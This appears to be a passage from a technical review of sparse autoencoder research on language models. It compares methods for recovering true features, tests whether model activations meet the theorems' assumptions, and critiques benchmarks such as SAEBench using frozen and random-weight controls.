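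Nelson and colleagues attribute the poor agreement mainly to optimisation. They reason that the multistep encoder must be expressive enough because it reconstructs activations best, so training must be failing to reach a consistent solution. They add that 4,096 latents may be too few to represent the activations properly. Another explanation is that many codes are almost equally good at the current level of error, and a more flexible encoder can reach more of them. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $K$ on GPT-2, reconstruction similarly improved but latents became less stable. The experiments so far can't distinguish between these explanations.

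The new methods also brought little benefit on SAEBench. Pythia's prediction loss was 3.906 when iSAE-ME's reconstructions replaced its activations and 3.974 with TopK's (lower is better). TopK was clearly better at removing an unwanted cue from a classifier, scoring 0.381 against iSAE-ME's 0.293. On the other two tests, their scores differed by only 0.001.

### Reweighting the reconstruction error

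The remaining two methods change the loss and can be added to almost any SAE. The reweighted SAE of Cui and colleagues aims to narrow the gap described earlier between the error in the code, $\|e\|^2$, and the error in the reconstruction, $\|De\|^2$, where $D$ holds the true directions. It multiplies the reconstruction error in each entry of the activation by a weight, which gives $\|\Gamma De\|^2$, where $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of weights. When the SAE's latents are the true directions, the two errors differ by

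$$e^\top\big(D^\top \Gamma^2 D - I\big)\,e$$

The weights should make this difference small. Cui and colleagues conclude that an entry should have a weight near 1 if it carries a single feature, and a smaller weight if several features share it.

In the earlier example, feature 1 is the only feature along the first dimension, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the second. Suppose the SAE overestimates feature 2 by $a$ and underestimates feature 3 by $a$. The squared error in the code is $2a^2$, but the reconstruction is off by $2a$, so its squared error is $4a^2$. Giving squared errors in the second dimension half the weight makes the two errors equal.

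Choosing the weights this way requires knowing $D$, which nobody does for a language model. Cui and colleagues use variance as a substitute, and in their main setting they make the weights proportional to it. They cite earlier work in which units that responded to a single concept had higher variance. But in their own data model, features are independent and vary equally, so a dimension that two features share has twice the variance of a dimension with one. In the example, the second dimension would get twice the weight of the first, so its squared errors would count four times as much, whereas under the theory they should count half as much.

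The method still helped on both synthetic data and real models. On synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, it brought the codes closer to the true ones when features were often active, with about the same reconstruction error. On Pythia-160M, Cui and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on all 12 layers and scored how well automatic explanations predicted each latent's activity. The method raised the score on every layer, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points and 3.8 on average. With weights proportional to the square root of the variance, the average gain was only 1.4 points, and scores fell slightly on two layers. Cui and colleagues also report gains on Llama-3-8B.

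These gains are evidence that reweighting can help, but they only weakly support the theory behind it. High-variance entries may contain patterns that are easier to describe, in which case weighting them more would favour latents that score well. The published reconstruction errors cover only synthetic data, so it isn't clear how reweighting affected reconstruction in the SAEs trained on Pythia.

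### Anchoring latents to known directions

Tang and colleagues designed feature anchoring because zero loss doesn't guarantee correct latents. It adds a penalty to keep the first $k$ latents close to $k$ known directions:

$$\lambda\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \|w_i - a_i\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\|d_i - a_i\|^2\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is a known direction, and $w_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder weights and decoder direction of the latent assigned to it. Fixing some latents is meant to guide the others to the right features.

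The paper says that anchoring restores identifiability, but none of its theorems is about the anchored loss, and a small example shows that the claim is too strong. Return to the three vectors in the plane and anchor the first latent to $v_1$. Give the second latent encoder weights $-2v_1$ and decoder direction $v_2$, so that it responds equally to features 2 and 3. Give the third latent encoder weights $v_3$ and decoder direction $v_3 - v_2$. When only feature 3 is active, the second and third latents both respond, and the decoder adds up

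$$v_2 + (v_3 - v_2) = v_3$$

The autoencoder also reconstructs the other two features exactly when each is active alone, so the loss on single features is zero even though the second latent still mixes two of them.

On synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, anchoring 100 features modestly improved recovery of the other 900. The share that a TopK SAE recovered at a cosine above 0.95 rose from 84.9% to 87.6%, or about 25 more features, and BatchTopK improved from 84.8% to 89.4%. L1 and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none of them with or without anchors. Choosing a better $K$ helped more than anchoring did, since a TopK SAE with $K = 32$ recovered every feature without anchors.

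Anchoring helped a JumpReLU SAE much more when features were rarer, raising recovery from 11.8% to 74.8% when each was active on about 0.5% of inputs. Anchoring may therefore be most useful where ordinary training nearly works. The paper reports even larger gains for L1 SAEs in another test, including a rise from 0% to 100% on data with 800 features. But that anchored SAE's reported average best-match cosine is only 0.44, which is far too low for every feature to have a close match.

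Tang and colleagues tested on real data using image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. They averaged the embeddings of each ImageNet class, such as "digital clock", and used 30 of these averages as anchors. Because the true features were unknown, they also measured recovery against the class averages. Recovery rose from 0% to about 24%, and the average cosine between a class and its best-matching latent rose from 0.52 to 0.85 for TopK.

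These matches may well come from the anchors themselves. CLIP embeddings share a large common component, so the averages of different classes point in similar directions. A latent anchored to one breed of dog could therefore count as a match for several other breeds without the SAE having learned anything about them. TopK and BatchTopK both had a recovery rate of exactly 24.13%, and a Matryoshka SAE had 24.45%, which would be expected if the same 30 anchors produced most of the matches. Subtracting the overall mean before computing the class averages would test this explanation.

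Tang and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, but only to show that resampling dead latents lowers the loss. Using anchors on a language model would require labelled examples of each anchored concept. A linear probe could already find a direction for each of those concepts, so anchors are worthwhile only if they also improve the latents for unlabelled concepts.

### The four methods compared

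| Method | What the theorem covers | Synthetic data | Real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group bias adaptation | In a simplified version with very many latents, every feature gets a matching latent | 100% of features recovered; TopK recovers 23% to 98%, depending on $K$ | Reconstruction about equal to TopK on Qwen2.5-1.5B; 0.37% of latents match across runs, against 0.32% for TopK |
| Identifiable SAE with multistep encoder | Two runs nearly agree if errors are tiny and co-active directions are well separated | Code overlap of 0.997, against 0.113 for TopK | Code overlap of 0.375 on Pythia-160M, against 0.398 for TopK, with lower reconstruction error |
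| Reweighted SAE | How weights change the difference between code error and reconstruction error | Codes closer to the truth when features are often active | Interpretability score up by 3.8 points on Pythia-160M |
| Feature anchoring | The ordinary loss allows wrong solutions; no theorem about anchoring itself | TopK recovery up from 84.9% to 87.6% | Recovery up from 0% to 24% on CLIP image embeddings, possibly because of the anchors themselves; no language-model test |

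## Do language model activations meet the theorems' assumptions?

Language model activations mostly don't meet the theorems' assumptions. Some concepts take up several dimensions, SAEs fail to reconstruct a sizeable part of the activations, and concepts occur together far more often than the recovery theorem of Chen and colleagues allows. Nobody knows the true features, so nobody can say how much their directions overlap. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a method can still work on data that its theorem doesn't cover. But nested concepts cause failures in practice as well as gaps in the proofs.

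### Is each feature a single direction?

In the theorems' data model, each feature has one direction and one strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one direction. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A feature combining latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and one covering dog breeds in the second, so neither would be irreducible.

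To search for irreducible features, researchers grouped an SAE's latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and plotted what each group reconstructed. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, one arranged the days of the week in a circle, another the months, and another the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by irreducibility score. The researchers couldn't tell whether other high-ranking groups also represented multidimensional concepts, so the search doesn't show how common such concepts are.

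They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they changed the position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a different day. GPT-2 has a weekday circle too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems.

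Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B behaves more like seven separate points than a continuous quantity, such as time passing from Monday to Tuesday. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven distinct clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that context gives to all seven days.

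If the weekdays are seven separate points, seven one-dimensional features could describe them. But the directions for adjacent days are only 44 to 60 degrees apart in the plane of the circle, which gives cosines of about 0.5 to 0.7. Unless the days also differ outside that plane, they still violate the theorems' assumption that feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

They are also a poor guide to continuous concepts. Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements of ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, and moving activations between known values changed the model's outputs smoothly. They replace the usual data model with a sum of points on curved surfaces, with each surface in its own small subspace. They also prove that $k$ latents can capture a surface in a $k$-dimensional subspace if the latents span the subspace, reconstruction is good, and all absolute cosines between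 decoder directions are below $1/(2k-1)$. The theorem assumes an ideal solver instead of the trained encoder.

For a circle centred on the origin, $k$ is 2 and the limit is $\tfrac13$. An SAE whose latents can't be negative needs at least three directions to cover the circle, and any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine of at least $\tfrac12$, which is over the limit. An ordinary SAE therefore can't meet the condition and has to cover the circle in pieces. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), L1 SAEs trained on a circle reached a slightly lower loss by using more latents, each active on a shorter arc. In an SAE trained on a language model's activations, this could leave fewer latents for rare features.

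The circles could instead come from correlated one-dimensional features. According to Shi and colleagues, Prieto and co-authors obtained a similar circle by compressing twelve such features. The evidence counts against the assumption of one direction per feature for a few well-studied concepts, but the assumption remains untested for most others.

### What do SAEs leave unexplained?

Chen and colleagues' theorem requires each activation to equal its sum of features exactly. Some older theorems allow noise, but usually only a simple kind, such as Gaussian. The errors of real SAEs are large and have a clear structure.

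Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied these errors. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the unexplained share of variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317}$$

where $M$ is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. If the curve continues beyond the widths they measured, no number of latents would bring the unexplained share below 18.6%.

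A linear map from the activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. The scores varied between SAEs, from 0.15 to 0.72 for the vector according to Shi and colleagues. Errors can be predictable even if the activations fit the data model. For example, an SAE that returned every activation 10% too short would have an error equal to a tenth of the activation, which a linear map could predict perfectly.

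The unpredictable part is harder to attribute to training. It stayed roughly constant as SAEs got wider, while the predictable part shrank. Larger SAEs mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. Replacing the one-pass encoder with a slower solver reduced the unpredictable part only slightly, so the amortisation gap can't explain most of it.

Activations may contain a dense component that no sparse dictionary can describe efficiently. Gao and co-authors, whose work Shi and colleagues review, compared SAEs trained on GPT-2 activations with SAEs trained on Gaussian noise. Their fitted exponents imply that doubling the number of latents would reduce the error by about 16% on the activations but only 3% on the noise, ignoring any constant error floor. If part of each activation resembled noise, wider SAEs would soon stop improving on that part.

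Shi and colleagues report that when Marks and co-authors removed SAE errors (the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct) from the residual stream, the model's performance fell severely. So far, trained SAEs haven't shown that activations are complete sparse sums. They haven't ruled it out either, since a better dictionary might exist that training doesn't find.

### How many features are active at once?

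The theorem assumes that the number of active features, $s$, stays fixed as the total number of features grows, and the accompanying simulations mostly use $s = 3$. SAEs for language models commonly use tens or hundreds of latents per token (L0), but L0 doesn't measure $s$, because researchers choose L0 and one curved concept may need several latents. However, indirect evidence from Gemma-2-2B, where latents became mixtures of features when L0 was well below 200, suggests that the true $s$ isn't close to 3.

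The theorem's condition on feature strength shows how far apart theory and practice are. Chen and colleagues scale each code so that its squared coefficients sum to 1, and every feature must sometimes reach a coefficient $h$ with

$$h^2 \gg \frac{\log\log n}{\log n}$$

For $n = 65{,}536$, the right-hand side is 0.22. With 80 equally strong features, each squared coefficient would be only 0.0125. Features of unequal strength could meet the condition, since each needs to be strong only some of the time, but every feature would sometimes have to account for over a fifth of an activation's total squared strength. That is plausible for a concept that the current token names directly, but less so for background properties such as the tone of a text. No one has tested whether most features ever reach that share.

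Some latents are active on a large share of all tokens, which contradicts sparsity more directly. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and Stolfo (2025) removed the subspace that these dense latents span and trained new SAEs on what was left. Far fewer dense latents appeared, which suggests that the originals reflect something in the activations rather than a training fault.

Dense latents often come in opposite pairs, as expected for a quantity that is present on every token and can be above or below its average. Sun and Stolfo linked some dense latents to the token's position in the text, its part of speech, and the model's uncertainty about the next token. So the assumption that every feature is rarely active appears to be false, although most features may still be sparse.

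### How often do features occur together?

Of the tokens that contain one feature, the fraction that also contain any other given feature must be far below $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features. For 65,536 features, $1/\sqrt n$ is 1 in 256, or 0.39%. If two features are independent, this fraction equals the second feature's overall frequency, so the condition also limits how common any single feature can be.

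| Second feature | Share of the first feature's tokens that contain it | Compared with the 0.39% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average feature, if 80 of 65,536 are active per token | 0.12% | About a third of it |
| Unrelated feature active on 1% of tokens | 1% | 2.6 times |
| Unrelated dense feature active on half of all tokens | 50% | 128 times |
| "Code", when the first feature is "Python code" | 100% | 256 times |

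An average feature meets the condition, though not by the wide margin that "far fewer" implies. Common features and nested concepts break it. Chen and colleagues' own SAE for Qwen2.5-1.5B has about 66,000 latents. Those whose peaks stood out most clearly from their usual values were typically active on about 1% of tokens. Some of that activity may be false alarms, but if these latents represent real features, many of those features are too common for the theorem.

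Features must also have similar frequencies. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the $r$th most common word appears about $1/r$ times as often as the most common one. Shi and colleagues cite measurements of token frequencies that fit this pattern, with an exponent near 1. If the frequencies of 65,536 concepts followed it too, the most common concept would appear 65,536 times as often as the rarest.

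The theorem allows frequencies to differ by some power of $\log n$ but doesn't specify which power, so no single dataset can strictly violate this condition. In the simulations, which are a better guide, a single target worked poorly below a relative frequency of 0.3, while groups still helped at 0.1. Under the power law, only the three most common features would be at least 0.3 times as frequent as the top one, and only the ten most common at least 0.1 times.

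A power law would also make the co-occurrence problem worse. Even if only three features were active on an average token, the most common would appear on about 26% of tokens, and the 65 most common would all exceed the 0.39% limit. Concepts are not words, and their frequencies are hard to count without knowing the features. But nested concepts clearly contradict the co-occurrence condition, and the available evidence makes balanced frequencies unlikely.

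### How much do feature directions overlap?

Superposition forces some overlap, but very little. For $n$ unit-length directions in $d$ dimensions, the largest absolute cosine must be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

With 65,536 features in the 1,536 dimensions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest absolute cosine between any two features must be at least 0.025. Random directions would typically have cosines of about this size, and even the closest of their two billion pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.16. A language model therefore has enough room to keep its features nearly perpendicular, but it may not do so.

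The overlap between a trained SAE's latents depends on which dictionary it learned, so measuring that overlap doesn't settle the question. In the earlier weekday example, the days share a component of length 1, and each day has a perpendicular component of length 0.3. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct these activations. One has a latent for "weekday" and a latent for each day's own component, with no overlap between them. The other has one latent per day, with cosines of $1/1.09 \approx 0.92$ between them. Opposite pairs of latents are similarly ambiguous, because they may represent two features or the two signs of one.

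Some evidence comes from the output layer of language models, which has a known direction for each token. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by Liu and co-authors that treats tokens as features. If the token directions were spread evenly, the average squared cosine between them would be about $1/d$, and a toy model predicts that a language model's loss would then fall in proportion to $1/d$. The fitted exponent for real models was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. This result is consistent with small overlaps on average, but the theorems depend on the largest overlaps. Tokens in the output layer may also be arranged differently from concepts in the middle of a model.

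The theorem also assumes that each feature's direction is random, regardless of the feature's meaning or which features it occurs with. The evidence contradicts this assumption more clearly. In Bhalla and colleagues' plots, nearby points have similar meanings, such as similar ages or colours. Shi and colleagues also describe toy models in which features that often occur together point in similar directions, because each then helps to reconstruct the other. Related features may therefore often occur together and also overlap strongly, which would make them especially hard to separate.

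Researchers can check Nelson and colleagues' condition on co-active latents, but it concerns the learned dictionary. No one has measured how much the true features overlap.

### What does each SAE design assume?

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that every SAE design adds its own assumptions about how concepts are arranged. The argument starts from a latent's receptive field, the set of activations that make it active. A latent can represent a single concept only if its receptive field matches the activations that contain that concept. The encoder limits the shapes that receptive fields can take, so each design can only separate concepts whose arrangement fits those shapes.

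In an L1 or JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK SAE with no biases, doubling an activation doubles every latent's value before the selection, so TopK selects the same latents. The receptive fields therefore depend on an activation's direction but not its length.

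Gupta and colleagues found a pattern that would suit neither design. They varied how strongly prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" favoured one day. As the prompts became less certain, activations moved towards the centre of the weekday circle, usually along the line for one of the two days. At even odds, their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the prompt was certain.

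In a simplified case, the activation contains only this weekday information and the circle is centred on the origin. A bias-free TopK SAE would then activate the same latents whether a Monday is certain or uncertain. An L1 or JumpReLU latent could respond only to Mondays beyond some distance from the origin, which are the certain ones. None of these SAEs could have a latent that is active only for uncertain Mondays.

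The training loss also assumes that tokens are independent, since it scores each one separately. Shuffling the tokens would not change the total loss, so training makes no use of the fact that neighbouring tokens often share concepts. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* shows that neighbouring patches of an image have related activations, and proposes a loss that takes this into account. The new loss improved recovery in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. This was a favourable test, because the synthetic data had the kind of dependence the loss was designed for, but it supports the argument that an SAE works better when its assumptions match the data.

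This mismatch affects the older theorems that assume each sample's code is drawn independently. Chen and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem because it sets conditions on how often features appear and co-occur across the whole dataset, regardless of token order.

### Can a method work when its assumptions fail?

The theorem's conditions are sufficient for recovery but may not be necessary. The earlier simulation with 128 features, in which half of the activations contained 3 features and half contained 20, supports this. If the features are chosen at random, an activation that contains a given feature has 20 features with probability 20/23. The chance that it also contains any particular second feature is

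$$\frac{20}{23}\cdot\frac{19}{127} + \frac{3}{23}\cdot\frac{2}{127} \approx 13\%$$

The theorem's limit is $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 8.8%. Group bias adaptation still recovered every feature when it used a wide range of targets, but with a single target, recovery fell sharply near the limit in the 256-feature simulation. The practical limit therefore seems to depend on the method and the data, and the theorem's formula may be too strict for moderately common, unrelated features.

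The same defence doesn't work for nested concepts. If "Python code" never appears without "code", absorption reconstructs the activations as well as the true features do, with a lower sparsity penalty. The true features therefore don't minimise this loss, so a better proof couldn't show that they do. Recovering them would require a different objective or extra information about which concepts are nested.

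## Can present tests tell whether an SAE has found real features?

Present tests can expose a bad SAE, but they can't confirm that an SAE has found a language model's real features. SAEs with some parts frozen at random values score almost as well as ordinary SAEs on several standard tests. On synthetic data, where researchers know the true features, an SAE can explain most of the variance and still recover almost none of them.

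### What researchers measure instead

Nobody knows a language model's true features, which *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* gives as a reason why there is little evidence that SAE interpretations are valid. Researchers instead measure things that an SAE with the right features should do well. SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests, covers reconstruction and the following:

| Test | What researchers do | What earns a high score |
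|---|---|---|
| Automatic explanation | One language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and a second uses the description to predict which other texts activate it | Correct predictions |
| Sparse probing | Pick the few latents most informative about a labelled concept, such as a profession, and train a classifier on those alone | Accurate classification |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | Replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" | The model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French |
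| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier on biased data in which, say, every doctor is male, then switch off the latents most associated with gender | The bias disappears |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switch off the latents that matter most to one profession's classifier | Classifiers for other professions still work |

A correct SAE should do well on these tests, but an SAE that has learned the wrong features can do well too. To find out how often this happens, researchers need either synthetic data or SAEs that they have spoiled on purpose.

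### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did both in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For the synthetic test, they drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. All features were equally common in one dataset, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs down to 0.0003%.

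| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three failing designs still explained about 67% of the variance on the first dataset. On the second, all four explained about 71%, although TopK recovered around five times as many features as the others.

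Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most common. With these frequencies, the top 9% of features account for about 59% of feature activity, and the top 43% for nearly 99%. TopK therefore found directions for the features behind almost all the activity in the data, but its explained variance was no better.

A rough calculation shows why reconstruction is such a weak test. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it. Using that direction removes $0.34^2$, or about 12%, of the activation's squared length. If each of 20 choices removed 12% of what was left, the remaining share would be

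$$0.88^{20} \approx 8\%$$

A thorough search through a completely random dictionary could explain about 90% of the variance, more than any trained SAE did on the long-tailed data.

Matching Pursuit SAEs choose their latents one at a time. In tests on *SynthSAEBench*, they had the best reconstruction of five designs but recovered the true features poorly. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions raised these SAEs' explained variance and lowered their recovery, because the extra overlap between features gave them more ways to fit an activation with the wrong latents.

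Reconstruction also stabilises long before the latents do, as it did on Gemma-2-2B. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, while decoder directions from different runs kept growing more similar for more than 1,000 epochs.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But on the equal-frequency data, a BatchTopK SAE given the TopK SAE's weights would probably reconstruct about as well. The failures therefore look more like training getting stuck than a flaw in the objective, and other training settings might have avoided them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's BatchTopK SAEs recovered every feature in smaller synthetic datasets when L0 was set correctly.

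The dataset also has unusually few dimensions for its number of total and active features. Ignoring the constant factor, compressed sensing requires $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions, which is 101 here, and the data had 100. For 160 active features out of 73,728, the same formula gives about 980, and activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions. The experiment is strong evidence that reconstruction doesn't imply recovery, but its recovery rates may not carry over to language models.

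### Synthetic data with nested and correlated features

*SynthSAEBench* imitates a language model more closely. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. About two thirds of the features form trees in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. Features also correlate across trees, and their frequencies follow a power law. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that a real model has more features than any SAE has latents.

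The main score treats each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature and averages the F1 scores. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain enough information to detect those features better than any SAE did. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because the classifiers had labels and because training rewards an SAE with too few latents for mixing correlated features into one latent. Raising L0 reduced missed detections but increased false positives, and no setting fixed both.

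*SynthSAEBench* argues that a design that fails on its benchmark is unlikely to work on a real language model, because the benchmark's data are built from linear features. That is a reasonable way to screen designs, but the results depend on who trains the SAEs. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the benchmark, the ranking reversed. With 100 active latents, TopK had an average best-match cosine of 0.83, while Matryoshka came last at 0.38. The two groups used different settings and measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, and these results alone don't show which design is better.

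Even when the true features are known, a test can overcount how many an SAE has recovered. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) warns that one latent can resemble several true features when their directions are highly correlated. In its correlated dataset, each of 16 features combines a random direction with weight $\sqrt{0.3}$ and a shared direction with weight $\sqrt{0.7}$. If the random directions were perpendicular to the shared one, a single latent along the shared direction would have a cosine of $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$ with all 16 features. At a threshold of 0.8, it would count as recovering every feature. Matching latents to features one-to-one, as *SynthSAEBench* does for its direction score, prevents this.

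### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs on a real model with three versions whose training was restricted. The frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random starting decoder directions. The frozen-encoder SAE keeps its random starting encoder weights, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen SAE can move each decoder direction only if its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at or above 0.8. If the standard tests measured feature learning, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher than all three.

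The researchers summarise the result as a near tie, with the best handicapped SAE on each test scoring 0.87 against the ordinary SAE's 0.90 on automatic explanation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The probing score comes from the SAE with a frozen decoder and the other two from the soft-frozen SAE. The table gives separate results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

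| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The fully frozen versions fall well short on reconstruction and editing. Across all models and layers, the ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on editing. The frozen SAEs therefore don't match the ordinary ones, but the margins are small for tests that should separate learned features from random ones.

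The frozen decoder scores well on probing because probing uses only the latents' values, which the encoder computes, and in this version the encoder trains normally. The frozen encoder is the fairer test of random detectors, and it does worse. It scored 0.64 on probing, where guessing gives 0.5, and only about 30% of its latents had an explanation score above 0.7. It probably beats guessing because the dictionary is so large. With 73,728 random detectors, one is likely to correlate with almost any concept.

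The RAVEL editing score also needs a baseline. It averages two parts, one for changing the target attribute and one for leaving the others alone, so an edit that did nothing could score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the frozen versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These similar scores may only mean that none of the SAEs could edit much at that layer. At layer 12, where editing clearly worked, the frozen decoder scored 0.55, only slightly better than doing nothing.

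### How random is a soft-frozen SAE?

The soft-frozen SAE is the only handicapped version that matches the ordinary one on editing. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can't have learned the true features, because in 2,304 dimensions the chance that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below $10^{-315}$.

This rules out an exact match but allows a partial one. Suppose a latent starts at the unit vector $r$ and the feature $v$ is perpendicular to it, as nearly every feature almost is. The latent can move to

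$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

which has a cosine of 0.8 with its start and 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a great deal of learning. The encoder, meanwhile, is free to learn whatever it likes. A tie with this SAE therefore doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones. It shows that the test can't distinguish a direction 53 degrees from a feature from one that may be much closer.

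The researchers also tried tighter limits, which leave less room for such partial matches:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a feature perpendicular to the start | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

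Editing in RAVEL works almost as well even when a typical latent is forced to stay more than 70 degrees from the feature. One likely reason is that the test learns which latents to swap, so many imprecise latents can combine into a precise edit. If so, RAVEL tests the dictionary as a whole, but people who label and steer single latents need each one to be accurate.

Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and the evidence supports this reading. If a spoiled SAE can pass a test, passing it doesn't prove that an SAE has found real features. The ordinary SAEs could still have found some, but the test can't show whether they did.

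### Explaining a transformer that has learned nothing

Another way to check a test is to degrade the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared TopK SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on the same models with random weights. It scored automatic explanations of 100 sampled latents per SAE. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones, but in the smallest models random weights gave noticeably lower scores.

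Explanation scores fell to near chance in a control that used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. In the random models, each token does have a consistent vector, and random layers largely preserve it. If an activation is a sparse sum $x = Dh$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)h$, a sparse sum with the same code and different directions. One latent from an untrained model responded to "papers", and another to "trainers". These latents are easy to explain and arguably correct, because token identity is a real feature of the activations. The high scores for random models show that an explanation score can't separate what a model has learned from what was already in its input, but they don't prove that SAEs invent features.

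Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate them. For each latent, they took the share $p_t$ of its activation that falls on each token $t$ in its strongest examples, and computed the entropy

$$-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, while latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only trained models had latents with both high entropy and good explanations. Entropy alone doesn't measure quality, because the control's latents had high entropy throughout but made no sense. The comparison of seeds on a random GPT-2 described earlier also distinguished trained from random models where explanation scores did not.

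### How reliable are the benchmark scores?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published in May 2026, audited six SAEBench measures in three ways. It repeated each test five times on the same SAE to measure noise. It followed SAEs through training to see whether scores rose and distinguished one SAE from another. It also trained 35 SAEs of five designs on *SynthSAEBench* data, built synthetic versions of three of the tests, and checked whether SAEs with better directions scored higher.

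The second column below is the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise, based on one Gemma Scope SAE. The third is the test's rank correlation with true recovery on synthetic data, which is 1 if the test ranks the SAEs correctly and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the correct one.

| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|---|
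| RAVEL | 0.004 | Needs a real language model |
| Automatic explanation | 0.016 | Needs real text |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.039 | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.039 | 0.60 |

SCR and TPP did badly in the audit. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training went on, which would wrongly suggest that an untrained SAE is better. At the usual setting of 10 latents, SCR ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above one that the audit had built from the true features, and that SAE's TPP score of 0.025 was below the test's noise threshold. The audit recommends dropping both tests. Group bias adaptation and the identifiable SAE both scored worse than TopK on SCR, but given these flaws, that is weak evidence against them.

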